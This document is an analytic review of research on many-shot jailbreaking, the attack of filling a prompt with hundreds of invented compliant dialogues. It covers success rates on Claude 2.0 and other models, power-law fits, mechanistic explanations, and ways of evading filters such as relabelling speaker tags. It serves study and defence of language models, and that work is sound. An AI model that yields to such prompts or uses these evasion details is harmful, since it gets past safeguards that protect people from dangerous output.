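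Whether to publish depends mostly on how long the attack would otherwise have stayed secret, which was probably not long. Wei and colleagues had described the five-example version in October 2023 and reported that its success rate rose with almost every added example. Wolf and colleagues had argued months earlier that longer prompts should succeed where shorter ones fail. Several companies were selling access to windows of 100,000 tokens or more. Anyone could have worked out the attack by combining these facts. If a delay would have gained only a few months, and the largest developers had been warned anyway, publishing looks like the better choice, though nobody can know how long the discovery would have taken.

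The argument about catastrophic risk, by contrast, becomes weaker as models improve. Anil and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the benefits of disclosure "currently" outweigh the risks, and that the use of models in fields such as defence and healthcare is minimal but likely to grow rapidly. By the same reasoning, a new attack on a much more capable model would call for more caution.

Anthropic did not release its code, its question sets or the model that had no harmlessness training. This did little to stop anyone from copying the attack, which takes only a sentence or two to describe. It mainly affected other researchers, who can't rerun Anthropic's main tests on the same questions.

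## What the 2024 experiments found on Claude 2.0

Claude 2.0 refused practically every malicious request when the prompt contained a handful of invented exchanges, or "shots", but answered more than half of them when it contained about two hundred. Anil and colleagues write that the attack "doesn't work at all" with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. Their table of success rates shows the same pattern but includes neither number, as it goes from 4 shots to 8 and stops at 205.

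### Malicious requests

The table gives the share of Claude 2.0's replies that the judge marked as harmful.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discrimination | Regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
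| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

If each rate comes from 256 replies, as the figures suggest, Claude 2.0 gave 2 harmful answers out of 1,024 with four shots and 6 with eight. A judge that is wrong about 2% of the time could have labeled all of these harmful by mistake, so "doesn't work at all" is fair at these shot counts. Averaged over the four categories, the rate starts to climb between 16 and 32 shots, from 2% to 11%, and reaches 29% at 64, 46% at 128 and 59% at 205.

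Calling the attack consistent is generous, because at 205 shots Claude 2.0 still refused about 60% of the violent and hateful requests and at least a quarter of the requests in every other category. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt at a violent request had an independent 39% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 92% of the time. Real attempts are probably less independent, because some requests may be much harder to get through than others, though the published averages don't show whether this is so.

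Anil and colleagues also report that the rate had not levelled off when their prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. In three of the categories, it rose by 10 to 22 points between 128 and 205 shots. Discrimination rose by only 3 points over that range, after rising 31 points between 64 and 128. The slowdown could be the start of a plateau or just noise, since each rate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. For the attack as a whole, the experiments found no length at which adding examples stopped helping, so they don't establish 59% as a ceiling.

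### Insults, personality questions and HarmBench

Eliciting insults took far fewer examples. Claude 2.0 was abusive in more than half of its replies after around 8 shots and in more than 90% after 256. The statement about 5 shots is very unlikely to be true of this set, because a method that produces abuse half the time with 8 examples very probably produces some with 5. The most likely reason for the difference is that refusal training concentrates on harmful requests. A question about Cantonese opera contains nothing to refuse, so the only obstacle is the model's tendency to be polite.

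On yes-or-no questions about psychopathy and four other personality traits, Claude 2.0 gave the undesirable answer close to 100% of the time once the prompt contained more than 128 shots. Models from other developers reached similar rates on psychopathy.

The team that repeated the attack with its own code found that, with 128 shots, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the 200 HarmBench requests, compared with an average of 46% on Anthropic's own questions at the same length. The two tests used different requests and examples, and GPT-4, which judged the HarmBench test, was fairly strict. The team took its invented exchanges from harmful answers that HarmBench had already collected from other models. Claude 2.0 complied least often with the kinds of request that had few such answers, and the team warned against reading those low rates as a sign of robustness.

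Many-shot jailbreaking worked on Claude 2.0 much more often than the several automated and hand-written jailbreaks HarmBench had already tried. The best of those, an automated method called PAIR, worked on 2% of requests, and asking directly never worked. The 2% comes from HarmBench's own classifier, which marks more replies as harmful than GPT-4 does, so the choice of judge can't explain the gap and if anything makes it look smaller.

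### The power law

The success rates give the impression of a threshold, with almost nothing happening up to 16 shots and a steep climb after that. The negative log-likelihood changes more smoothly. On every set of questions, Anil and colleagues found that it follows a power law as the number of shots grows:

average negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of shots.
- C sets the height of the curve. If K is zero, C is the value with one shot. A high C means that the harmful answer starts out very unlikely.
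- α, the exponent, sets how fast the value falls as shots are added. If α were 0, the examples would have no effect.
- K is the floor. However many shots the prompt holds, the average never drops below K.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log C − α·log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The researchers call the height of that line the intercept. When K is above zero, the line flattens as it approaches the floor.

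If C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the value is 8 divided by the square root of the number of shots, so every fourfold increase in shots halves it. These numbers are only an illustration and don't describe Claude 2.0 or any other model. Raising e to the power of minus the value gives the typical probability of the harmful answer.

| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
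| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

The value halves at every step, but a tester who sampled 20 replies at each length would probably see no harmful ones with 1 or 4 shots and two or three with 16. The attack would seem to suddenly start working at around ten examples, although the trend doesn't change there. This probably explains much of why five examples looked harmless on Claude 2.0.

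The example also gives a way to compare defences. Say a developer wants to keep the typical probability below 37%, which the attacker reaches with 64 shots. Doubling C from 8 to 16 raises the number needed to 256. Halving α from 0.5 to 0.25 raises it to 4,096. A floor of K = 2 keeps the probability under 14% at any length. Raising C therefore buys time, which longer context windows can use up again, while lowering α or raising K does something more lasting. (Anthropic's attempts to train the problem away mostly raised C.)

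Anil and colleagues suggest using the power law to predict how long a prompt an attack will need. That works only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the measured range. In the illustration, reaching a typical probability of 90% would take about 5,800 shots, more than twenty times the most Anthropic tried. If the curve has a floor, even one too small to notice at 256 shots, 90% could be unreachable.

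#### How well the law fits

The power-law fit is convincing on the personality questions, where the values fall across several powers of ten and still lie close to a line. The evidence is weaker for the malicious requests, whose values stay roughly between 560 and 400 and are charted only to about 64 shots. If K were zero, that drop would mean an exponent of about 0.08. With a drop this small, a power law and other gently falling curves would all look nearly straight on logarithmic axes, so the data do little to distinguish them. The paper charts its fits but doesn't give the fitted values of C, α or K, which makes this hard for readers to check.

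In an appendix, the researchers say that they haven't settled the exact form of the curve, and they offer a variant that they think may be more accurate, the bounded power law:

C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The new parameter n_c marks roughly where the examples begin to have a noticeable effect. The original formula goes to infinity at zero shots, which is wrong for a model that has some small chance of misbehaving without any examples. The bounded version gives C + K there. With C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 and n_c = 15, the value is 8 with no examples, 7.75 with one and 5.7 with fifteen, so the first few have very little effect. The researchers tested the bounded version on an older family of Anthropic models and found that it fitted the results on the psychopathy questions well even with few shots. They note that it may fit better simply because it has one more parameter to adjust.

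### Changing the layout and the topic

A developer might try to detect the attack by its layout, since hundreds of alternating user and assistant turns in one message look odd. To find out how much the layout matters, Anil and colleagues marked the two speakers in three other ways and repeated the insult test. The height of the curve changed substantially, but its slope hardly did. The altered layouts seemed to work slightly better than the standard one, possibly because safety training had never covered them.

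A filter that looks for the usual tags would stop people who copy the published method exactly, but anyone else could get around it by changing the labels. The scope of the test is uncertain, because Anthropic's April 2024 version lists translating the dialogues into another language as one of the three changes, while the later NeurIPS version says that the researchers translated only the speaker labels. If the later version is right, the test did not cover prompts written in other languages.

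The NeurIPS version also looks for an explanation in the model's internal activity. The researchers used 1,000 ordinary conversations to calculate the average difference between the activity at a user tag and at an assistant tag. They then replaced the tags with unrelated words in 100 other conversations and measured how closely the activity at those words matched this difference. The match improved steadily over the first few exchanges, apparently because the model was inferring from the pattern of the conversation which word stood for which speaker. It did so even when the assistant spoke first, which doesn't happen in normal use. This correlation doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it generates replies, but it fits the finding that relabelling the speakers doesn't change the slope.

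In the topic tests, the researchers asked for deceptive content after giving examples that contained none. The attack worked about as well as usual when the examples covered all the other categories, but it failed when they all came from the discrimination category.

The results for deception may overstate how well the method works, since that category had the highest success rate in the main test. Anil and colleagues tested each of the four categories using only examples from other categories. The attack was weaker on most of them, but it still improved steadily as they added shots. In the HarmBench test, examples from the same category as the request raised the success rate, especially when there were few of them. The researchers concluded that similar examples help but that variety can make up for their absence. They speculated that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a "universal"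 jailbreak for any request, but they didn't test this.

A filter that scans the examples for the most dangerous subjects could miss an attack whose examples are all about something milder. It would do better to check the whole pattern of requests and compliant answers, as well as the final request. The failure of the narrow examples is more encouraging, because it means that a long run of bad behaviour on one subject doesn't automatically undo a model's training on every other subject.

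Anil and colleagues also found that combining the attack with other published jailbreaks could reduce the number of examples it needed.

### Ordinary in-context learning as the explanation

Anthropic's researchers think the attack succeeds without any unusual mechanism, and the company described it in its announcement as a special case of in-context learning.

The main evidence is that harmless tasks produce the same kind of curve. The researchers took six public sets of questions, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense reasoning, and measured how the likelihood of the right answer changed as they added worked examples to the prompt. The negative log-likelihood again followed a power law. They ran these tests on the base model for Claude 2.0, before any safety training, though the announcement's caption lists the model only as Claude 2.0. The harmful curves came from the finished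 product, so the two sets of curves differ in model as well as task. Testing both on the same model would have made a cleaner comparison.

#### Larger models

Anil and colleagues attacked five models of the Claude 2.0 family, labelled from "tiny" to "huge" and all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger ones tended to need fewer examples to reach the same likelihood of a harmful answer, and their curves were steeper. This is a second piece of evidence that the attack depends on in-context learning, because larger models are often better at it.

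The finding about the largest models is the most worrying, because those models could also do the most damage, but it is one of the least well supported. The paper doesn't name the set of questions behind the chart, although the values, around 0.1 to 1, fit the yes-or-no personality questions much better than the malicious requests. It refers readers to an appendix for the results on insults, but the charts there cover psychopathy questions and two harmless sets.

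The two harmless sets were TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often get wrong, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. For both, the researchers fitted a single formula to models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The formula's exponent is the same for every size, and its values are lower throughout for larger models. So the larger models were better at the tasks, but they didn't learn faster from the examples. The formula failed on the psychopathy questions. Anthropic was suitably careful in its announcement, writing that larger models tend to be better at in-context learning "at least on some tasks" and that this "might" help explain why the attack is often more effective on them.

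Size is not the only thing that affects how well a model resists these attacks. In 2023 work by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 resisted attacks with five examples far better than the small open model Vicuna, presumably because it had better safety training. The finding about size comes from comparing models from one developer with similar training, so it doesn't show how products from different companies would rank.

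#### What the curves leave open

The harmful and harmless curves are similar, as one would expect if in-context learning were behind both, but this is fairly weak evidence taken alone. Two processes can follow the same kind of curve for different reasons, as city sizes and earthquake strengths do in roughly following power laws. A stronger test would be to interfere with the parts of the model that do in-context learning and see whether the attack weakens by the same amount. Anil and colleagues didn't try this, and they say only that the matching curves provide "some evidence".

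A good fit to a power law also doesn't show how the learning works. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from the idea that a model uses each example to update its guess about which task it is facing, following Bayes's rule. Wolf and colleagues had relied on a similar idea in their proof about long prompts. The simplest form of this idea predicts a curve unlike the one in Anthropic's data. In the earlier made-up case, a bad writer starts with a share of one in a million and gains a factor of ten with each piece of text. If only the bad writer ever gives the harmful answer, the negative log-likelihood falls from 13.8 to 6.9 after three pieces, 0.7 after six, and practically zero after nine. This curve drops at a steady rate and then collapses, while a power law falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

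Arora and colleagues use a more flexible version of the formula, with separate terms for the probability the model initially assigns to each task, how efficiently it learns, and the probability it assigns to each example. On GPT-2, an older and much smaller family of models, this formula was as accurate as the existing ones. They also imitated the jailbreak on a small scale by training a model to suppress something it could do, then putting examples in the prompt to bring the behaviour back. Their formula predicted when it would return. Their theory is also one of in-context learning, so these results don't count against that explanation, but they do mean that several quite different accounts of the mechanism can fit the data about equally well.

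Each added example also makes the prompt longer, so Anthropic's main experiments changed the number of examples and the prompt length together. In 2025, researchers disagreed about which of the two makes the attack succeed. The topic test partly answers this question, because a long series of discrimination examples failed where a varied series succeeded. Length alone can't be enough, although it might still contribute.

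The model may learn a general habit of saying yes, or something narrower, such as that harmful requests get answers in this conversation. The failure of the discrimination examples suggests that a general habit is too simple an explanation, and the success of the varied ones suggests that the lesson isn't tied to one subject. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) uses prompts that mix harmless and harmful examples to see whether the two add up to one tendency to comply or work separately. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports that, as harmful examples accumulate, the model's internal representation of the final request drifts away from the region associated with refusals. This suggests that the examples change how the model interprets the request as well as which words it is likely to copy.

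#### Induction heads

Anil and colleagues built a simplified mathematical model of how in-context learning might work, to show that a power law is at least a plausible result. The model starts from attention heads, components of a language model that carry information from earlier parts of the text to the current position. One type, the induction head, finds earlier occurrences of the current token and makes whatever followed them more likely to come next. For example, if the text has contained "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway".

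The simplified model has three steps:

1. The early layers of the network condense each example into a summary stored at its last token.
2. A single attention head pays equal attention to all these summaries and averages them.
3. The remaining layers combine the average with the final question and write the answer.

Each summary contains the task common to all the examples (such as naming the colour of a thing) and details specific to its own example (banana, yellow). Averaging the summaries makes the specific details cancel out, so the head passes on mostly the common task when there are a hundred examples, but a lot of irrelevant detail when there is only one. As in any average of random quantities, the leftover detail typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as many examples leave half as much.

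In Anthropic's April 2024 version, this argument leads to an exponent of 1/2 for varied examples and 1 for exact repetitions of the same text. The NeurIPS version corrects the first figure to 1, so the exponent is the same in both cases. The leftover detail is equally likely to push the answer either way, so its main effect averages out over many prompts and only a smaller effect remains. The NeurIPS version also describes a second route to the same exponent. The head always wastes a little attention on the marker at the start of the text, and the marker's share shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

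The averaging argument shows how fast the success rate approaches its limit, but not from which direction. Depending on how the later layers respond, the rate could fall toward the limit instead of rising. The attention wasted on the starting marker explains a rise more naturally, because the examples gain influence as the marker's influence fades.

The model also gives an exponent of 1 for a network of any size, which the measurements don't obviously support, since Anthropic's larger models had steeper curves than its smaller ones. A single head that treats every example alike may be too simple to capture this, because real networks contain many attention heads doing different things. Anil and colleagues leave testing the mechanism to future work, so the induction-head account is best taken as a hypothesis. Part of it has some independent support. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From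 Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* cites 2024 research that traced the influence of false or harmful examples to the later stages of a model's processing and linked it to induction heads that copy misleading text from the prompt.

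## Tests on other models, 2024 to 2026

If many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning used for harm, it should work on any capable chat model, since they all learn from examples in the prompt. Nearly all the evidence in the 2024 paper comes from Claude 2.0, but three of its co-authors also tested models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. In 2025, researchers outside Anthropic tried the attack on newer open models.

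### GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B

Anthropic compared five models: Claude 2.0, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a 16,000-token window, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Mistral 7B, a small open model. The researchers asked each model the yes-or-no questions about psychopathy after a growing number of invented question-and-answer pairs in which the assistant gave the psychopathic answer. Around 128 pairs were enough to get all five models to give psychopathic answers, and with more pairs the share of those answers came close to 100% for every model.

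The likelihood curves are more informative than the final rates. Once the prompt held enough pairs, the negative log-likelihood of the bad answer fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes for each of the five models, as a power law predicts. In-context learning, which all five models share, explains this much better than an accident of Claude's training, because four companies trained the models separately.

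The comparison gives little evidence about dangerous requests, though, because the 2024 paper has no results on malicious requests or insults for the four models from other companies. At around 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave the bad answer to nearly every personality question but complied with only 46% of the malicious requests on average. So it takes roughly 128 shots to change a one-word answer about character, and a dangerous request may well take more.

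Wei and colleagues report in their revised results that GPT-4 and a smaller Llama 2 complied with most of the harmful requests after no more than twenty invented exchanges. The weakness in these two models therefore extends beyond personality questions.

Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens limited the number of pairs in its prompts. A window that size holds 128 pairs only if each takes 32 tokens or fewer, or about 24 words including the role tags. A one-sentence question with a one-word answer just fits, but nobody could have tested Llama 2 with many more pairs than that. Its result is therefore the least informative of the five about very long prompts.

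Anil and colleagues left Google's models out of the charts of probability readings because the models gave none. They also left these models out of the chart of plain answer rates, which required only asking the questions and counting the replies. The second omission is unfortunate because Google had the longest context window of any of these companies in early 2024, and readers might wrongly take its absence as a sign that Gemini resisted the attack.

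### HarmBench and Claude 2.0

The HarmBench test used the same model, Claude 2.0, but changed almost everything else. The model complied with 31% of the requests at 128 shots. In HarmBench's earlier published data, which covered a range of jailbreaks on 18 models, Claude 2.0 was one of the hardest to break. Human-written jailbreaks and prompts that try to persuade the model all failed on it. The margin of error on the 31% is roughly 6 points either way, so the result is still far above the 2% that the best earlier method achieved.

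The team used HarmBench's 200 "standard" requests, which cover six subjects, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. It left out the requests for copyrighted text and those that depend on images or a supplied passage. For its invented exchanges, the team used other models' published replies, which covered all 200 requests. This makes the attack look easier to mount, because the raw material was already public. Claude 2.0's answers to these requests also added less than the rate suggests, since anyone could already read another model's answer to the same question.

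Combining the method with other published jailbreaks raised the success rate to around 40%. The test did not include the other models in HarmBench's collection, so it confirms the finding for Claude 2.0 with new requests and new code but doesn't show whether another company's model would have complied more or less often.

### Small open models in 2025

In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) tested the attack on five open models released between May and December 2024, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They focused on a strengthened version of the attack, which did better than the plain one. Their baseline results for the plain version show how newer models respond to the method Anthropic published.

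They used uncensored open models to generate invented exchanges on 12 topics from Anthropic's usage policy. Then they put randomly chosen exchanges in front of the 520 requests in AdvBench, the collection that Wei and colleagues had also used. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer, according to Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Shots | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GLM-4 9B | OpenChat 3.6 8B |
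|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| 8 | 3% | 3% | 34% | 44% |
| 16 | 16% | 7% | 34% | 45% |
| 32 | 32% | 9% | 32% | 48% |
| 64 | 45% | 11% | 36% | 51% |
| 128 | 42% | 11% | 33% | not tested |

Llama 3.1 8B behaves most like Claude 2.0. The attack's success rate rose from 0.6% without examples to 45.0% with 64, even though Meta had trained the model specifically against long-context attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery also attacked Llama models in 2025, as part of their work on defences. On Qwen 2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the rate rose slowly to 11.0% and then roughly levelled off. On GLM-4 9B, from another Chinese developer, it rose from about 1% to 34.2% with the first eight examples and gained nothing from the next 120, so the attack on this model is a few-shot jailbreak that doesn't depend on a long context window. OpenChat refused so unreliably that a quarter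 of the requests succeeded with no examples, so the attack had less refusal behaviour to overcome.

The fifth model, OLMo 2 7B, has a context window of about 4,000 tokens. On a subset of 50 requests, Llama Guard flagged no answers as harmful with eight examples, two with 16 and one with 32. These low counts may be due to good refusal training or to the short prompts. Fifty requests are also too few to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 8%.

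The slight fall in Llama 3.1's attack success rate after 64 shots may not be noise. With 520 requests, each rate on AdvBench has a margin of about 4 points, so the 3-point drop there means little by itself. But the rate also fell on HarmBench, from 43.0% to 40.3%, and it fell under both scoring methods used by Ma and colleagues. The attack on Llama 3.1 had probably levelled off by 64 shots, while the attack on Claude 2.0 was still becoming more effective at 205.

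The prompts were also shorter than Anthropic's. Since 32 exchanges fitted into OLMo 2's window, the exchanges can't have averaged much more than 125 tokens each, less than half the length of Anthropic's. At that length, 128 exchanges come to about 16,000 tokens, an eighth of the context windows of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GLM-4. The baseline therefore tests the number of examples reasonably well but leaves most of those models' windows empty, and in 2025 researchers argued about whether filling them would have made a difference.

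#### Three tries and two judges

Ma and colleagues gave the attack three attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them worked. That is a sensible way to think about a real attacker, but it raises every number in the table. If all requests were equally easy and the attempts independent, a rate of 45.0% over three attempts would mean about 18% on a single attempt, because

1 − (1 − 0.18)³ ≈ 0.45.

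If the same requests succeeded every time and the others never did, the single-attempt rate would also be 45%. Llama 3.1's single-attempt rate is presumably between these two figures, and Qwen 2.5's between 4% and 11%.

Anthropic's rates for Claude 2.0 seem to count one reply per prompt. The model's average of 46% at 128 shots could have been as high as 84% under the three-attempt rule used for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1, at 42%, was therefore quite possibly much harder to break than Claude 2.0. The comparison is rough, because the requests and the judges also differed.

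The second scoring method counted a reply as a success if it contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases. On some models, its results differed greatly from Llama Guard's. With 32 examples, the attack's success rate on Qwen 2.5 was 46% by the phrase list and 9% by Llama Guard. With no examples, the rates were 16% and almost zero. Qwen 2.5 apparently often avoided a harmful answer without using any of the listed phrases, perhaps by changing the subject or answering a milder question. By the phrase list alone, it looked about as vulnerable as Llama 3.1.

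On GLM-4 the disagreement ran the other way. With eight examples, the success rate was 34% by Llama Guard and 25% by the phrase list, so at least about 9% of requests got a reply that contained a refusal phrase but that Llama Guard classified as harmful. A model can apologise and then comply anyway, which the phrase list would miss. Llama Guard can also be wrong, and Ma and colleagues' main results don't show which method was right in these cases. For Llama 3.1 the methods agree to within about 5 percentage points at every length from 16 shots up, so its figures are the most trustworthy of the set.

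#### A different set of requests

Ma and colleagues repeated the test on 400 HarmBench requests, and the ranking changed.

| Requests | Shots | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0 | 1% | 0% |
| AdvBench | 128 | 42% | 11% |
| HarmBench | 0 | 26% | 33% |
| HarmBench | 128 | 40% | 49% |

Qwen 2.5 looks about four times as safe as Llama 3.1 on AdvBench but somewhat less safe on HarmBench. Both models complied with many HarmBench requests before the attacker added any examples, which helps explain why their ranking changes. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and Llama 3.1 complied with those almost every time under the plain attack. The examples raised Llama 3.1's compliance rate by 14 points and Qwen 2.5's by 16.

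A statement such as "Qwen 2.5 resists many-shot jailbreaking" would therefore be based on one collection of requests. The 31% that Anthropic measured on Claude 2.0 also comes from HarmBench, but only from the 200 standard requests, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures either.

### From one model to another

Ma and colleagues tested only small models, partly because earlier research had found that the strength of an attack stays fairly stable within a family of models and varies mostly between families. If that holds for many-shot jailbreaking, an 8-billion-parameter Llama can stand in for a much larger one. In Anthropic's experiments, however, the attack tended to need fewer examples on the larger models in the Claude 2.0 family. That finding has weaknesses, but it gives reason to suspect that results on small models understate the problem in large ones.

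Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for caution in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 mixtures of training text, they took three models that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order in which it reads the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared which prompts each model refused.

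Results across prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two copies of the same underlying model that had gone through separate rounds of safety training. The correlation was 0.811 between two models trained on the same text from different random starts, and slightly lower, at 0.779, when the mixture of text differed. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on a given model was still the best in 67% of comparisons after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new random start.

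Which jailbreak works best on a model therefore depends partly on chance in its training, and a company that trained the same model again could end up with a different worst weakness. Tests on one model are still useful for others, because strong jailbreaks mostly stay strong even though their order changes. Chang and colleagues also took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model trained on the same text from a different random start, where the prompts succeeded about 93% as often.

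The models had only 1 billion parameters, and the researchers dropped every prompt too long for the context window, so the study didn't cover prompts with hundreds of examples. If many-shot jailbreaking behaves like the jailbreaks they tested, a model similar to a vulnerable one is probably vulnerable too, but the number of examples needed could be quite different. The contrast between GLM-4 at eight shots and Llama 3.1 at 64 fits this, although those two models differ in much more than their random seeds.

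### What the answers are worth

An answer that a judge calls harmful can still be wrong. Checking whether instructions for a weapon would work takes rare expertise and is itself dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by teaching models to refuse harmless questions whose answers are easy to check, then jailbreaking the models and grading their answers.

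The questions were mostly school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, with 1,000 of each. In the simplest version, a system message told the model not to answer questions on the subject. In another, the researchers fine-tuned the model on refusals. Llama 3.1 70B refused more than 95% of the mathematics problems with either method. In a third version, the researchers reworded the problems to seem to be about something harmful, such as counting bombs, and relied on the model's own safety training to produce refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused about 93% of those.

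They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that disappears when someone jailbreaks it:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak is measured only on the questions the model answered. Suppose a model normally gets 90 out of 100 problems right, but after a jailbreak it refuses 40 and gets 48 of the other 60 right. Its accuracy is then 80%, so the tax is (90 − 80)/90, or about 11%. Because refusals are excluded, an attack can have a low tax and still fail most of the time.

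Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak, and many-shot jailbreaking was among those that reduced accuracy least. They report minimal loss with 50, 100 and 200 examples. Methods that have a second model rewrite the request until it gets through, including PAIR, reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 92%. This is probably because rewriting can distort the question or bury it in a story, while a many-shot prompt leaves the final question as the attacker wrote it.

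This result weakens the reassurance that a jailbroken model will answer badly, though that reassurance was never very strong for this attack. The test may also make the attack look slightly better than it is. The invented dialogues were about the forbidden subject, and if they contained correct solutions to mathematics problems, they could have helped the model as worked examples do and hidden a small loss of accuracy. An attacker whose prompt contains careless or false answers may get careless answers back.

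The study also measures whether a jailbreak preserves a model's knowledge, but it does not show how much a particular model knows about weapons. A small model that gives confident, wrong instructions before a jailbreak will presumably give the same ones afterwards. Jailbreaks become more worrying as models become more capable, because the attack can unlock more.

### Newer Claude models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from professional testers or from outsiders who had reported them for a reward. The researchers measured accuracy on five sets of harmless biology questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

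The study does not test many-shot jailbreaking as Anthropic described it in 2024. Of its 28 jailbreaks, 19 are ciphers that disguise the text, and only one is labeled many-shot. The examples in that one are harmless classification tasks, not dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of the number of shots, and its averages mostly reflect how well Claude models can decode ciphers. The more capable models lose less performance largely because they decode the ciphers correctly.

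Across the 28 jailbreaks, accuracy fell further the more tokens a jailbreak added, with a correlation of 0.69. Nikolić and colleagues nevertheless found hardly any loss of accuracy from many-shot prompts, which are among the longest jailbreaks. Complexity, rather than length, may explain both results. Longer jailbreaks in the 2026 set usually had more instructions or decoding for the model to work through, and Zhu and colleagues themselves use the token count as a rough measure of complexity. A many-shot prompt of two hundred question-and-answer pairs is long but simple. This explanation is a guess, because neither study varied the length while keeping the complexity the same.

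If the 2025 and 2026 findings both hold, a successful many-shot attack on a strong current model would probably get answers close to the model's best. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers who argue that a model is safe should not count on jailbreaks to make it less capable. They tested a single company's models on multiple-choice questions. They also ran a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training carried out a longer task in steps. A subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance on that task by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore have almost no effect on the quality of a single answer but could considerably reduce the quality of longer work.

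The older experiments don't show how often the attack would succeed on these models. Anil, Wei and Ma and their colleagues measured success rates by number of shots only on models released in 2024 or earlier. Even for Anthropic's own products, the 2024 figures were partly out of date when they were published, because the company had already put mitigations in place. The rates could be higher or lower on newer models. Larger models may learn faster from examples and have room for more of them, but developers have known about the attack for more than two years and have had time to train against it and filter prompts.

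Zhu and colleagues provide limited evidence about filtering. They sent 25 harmful biology requests through each jailbreak to Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and recorded how often the exchange got past Anthropic's classifier, a separate model that detects and blocks dangerous biology. An automatically optimised attack, one hand-written prompt and some of the complex ciphers often got through. The classifier caught nearly everything else, apparently including the jailbreak labelled many-shot. A plain many-shot prompt about biological weapons should be even easier to catch, because it contains hundreds of harmful exchanges in ordinary language. The classifier covers only biology, however, so it would not block a many-shot prompt about fraud or harassment.

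## The 2025 dispute over examples and length

In its main 2024 experiments, Anthropic made prompts longer by adding examples, and it attributed the effect to the examples. But a very long prompt might weaken a model's refusals whatever it contains, in which case the harmful dialogues would matter mainly for their length.

Lu and colleagues had already given some reason to suspect length, having found that each of 16 models gave fewer safe answers when a long document came with a risky instruction. The cause also affects what a developer should look for, because a filter that searches a prompt for hundreds of harmful questions and answers would not flag hundreds of pages of harmless text.

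### Filling the prompt with something else

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the two causes by filling prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text. Their main tests covered six open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B, 14B and 72B. For the final request, they used 50 clearly harmful questions, after dropping any that models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o would answer without an attack. They ran each test five times, reshuffling the examples each time, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies.

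Some prompts contained pairs of harmful questions and answers. The pairs averaged about 1,000, 256 or 64 tokens, so a prompt of a given length could hold about sixteen times as many of the shortest pairs as of the longest. Other prompts contained harmless questions and answers, a mixture of harmful and harmless ones, ordinary prose, or meaningless placeholder text.

Kim and colleagues concluded that success depended mainly on the length of the prompt and much less on the number of examples. More examples did not reliably help. On several models the success rate rose, fell and then rose again as the prompt grew, whereas on Claude 2.0 it had climbed fairly steadily. Harmless or meaningless text often worked as well as harmful examples, and on the Llama models it often worked better. With pairs of about 256 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to at most 10% of requests after harmful pairs,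 22% after harmless ones and 40% after meaningless ones. Kim and colleagues inferred that the models develop "a general tendency to generate responses regardless of content type" rather than learning anything specifically harmful from the prompt.

### What the detailed figures add

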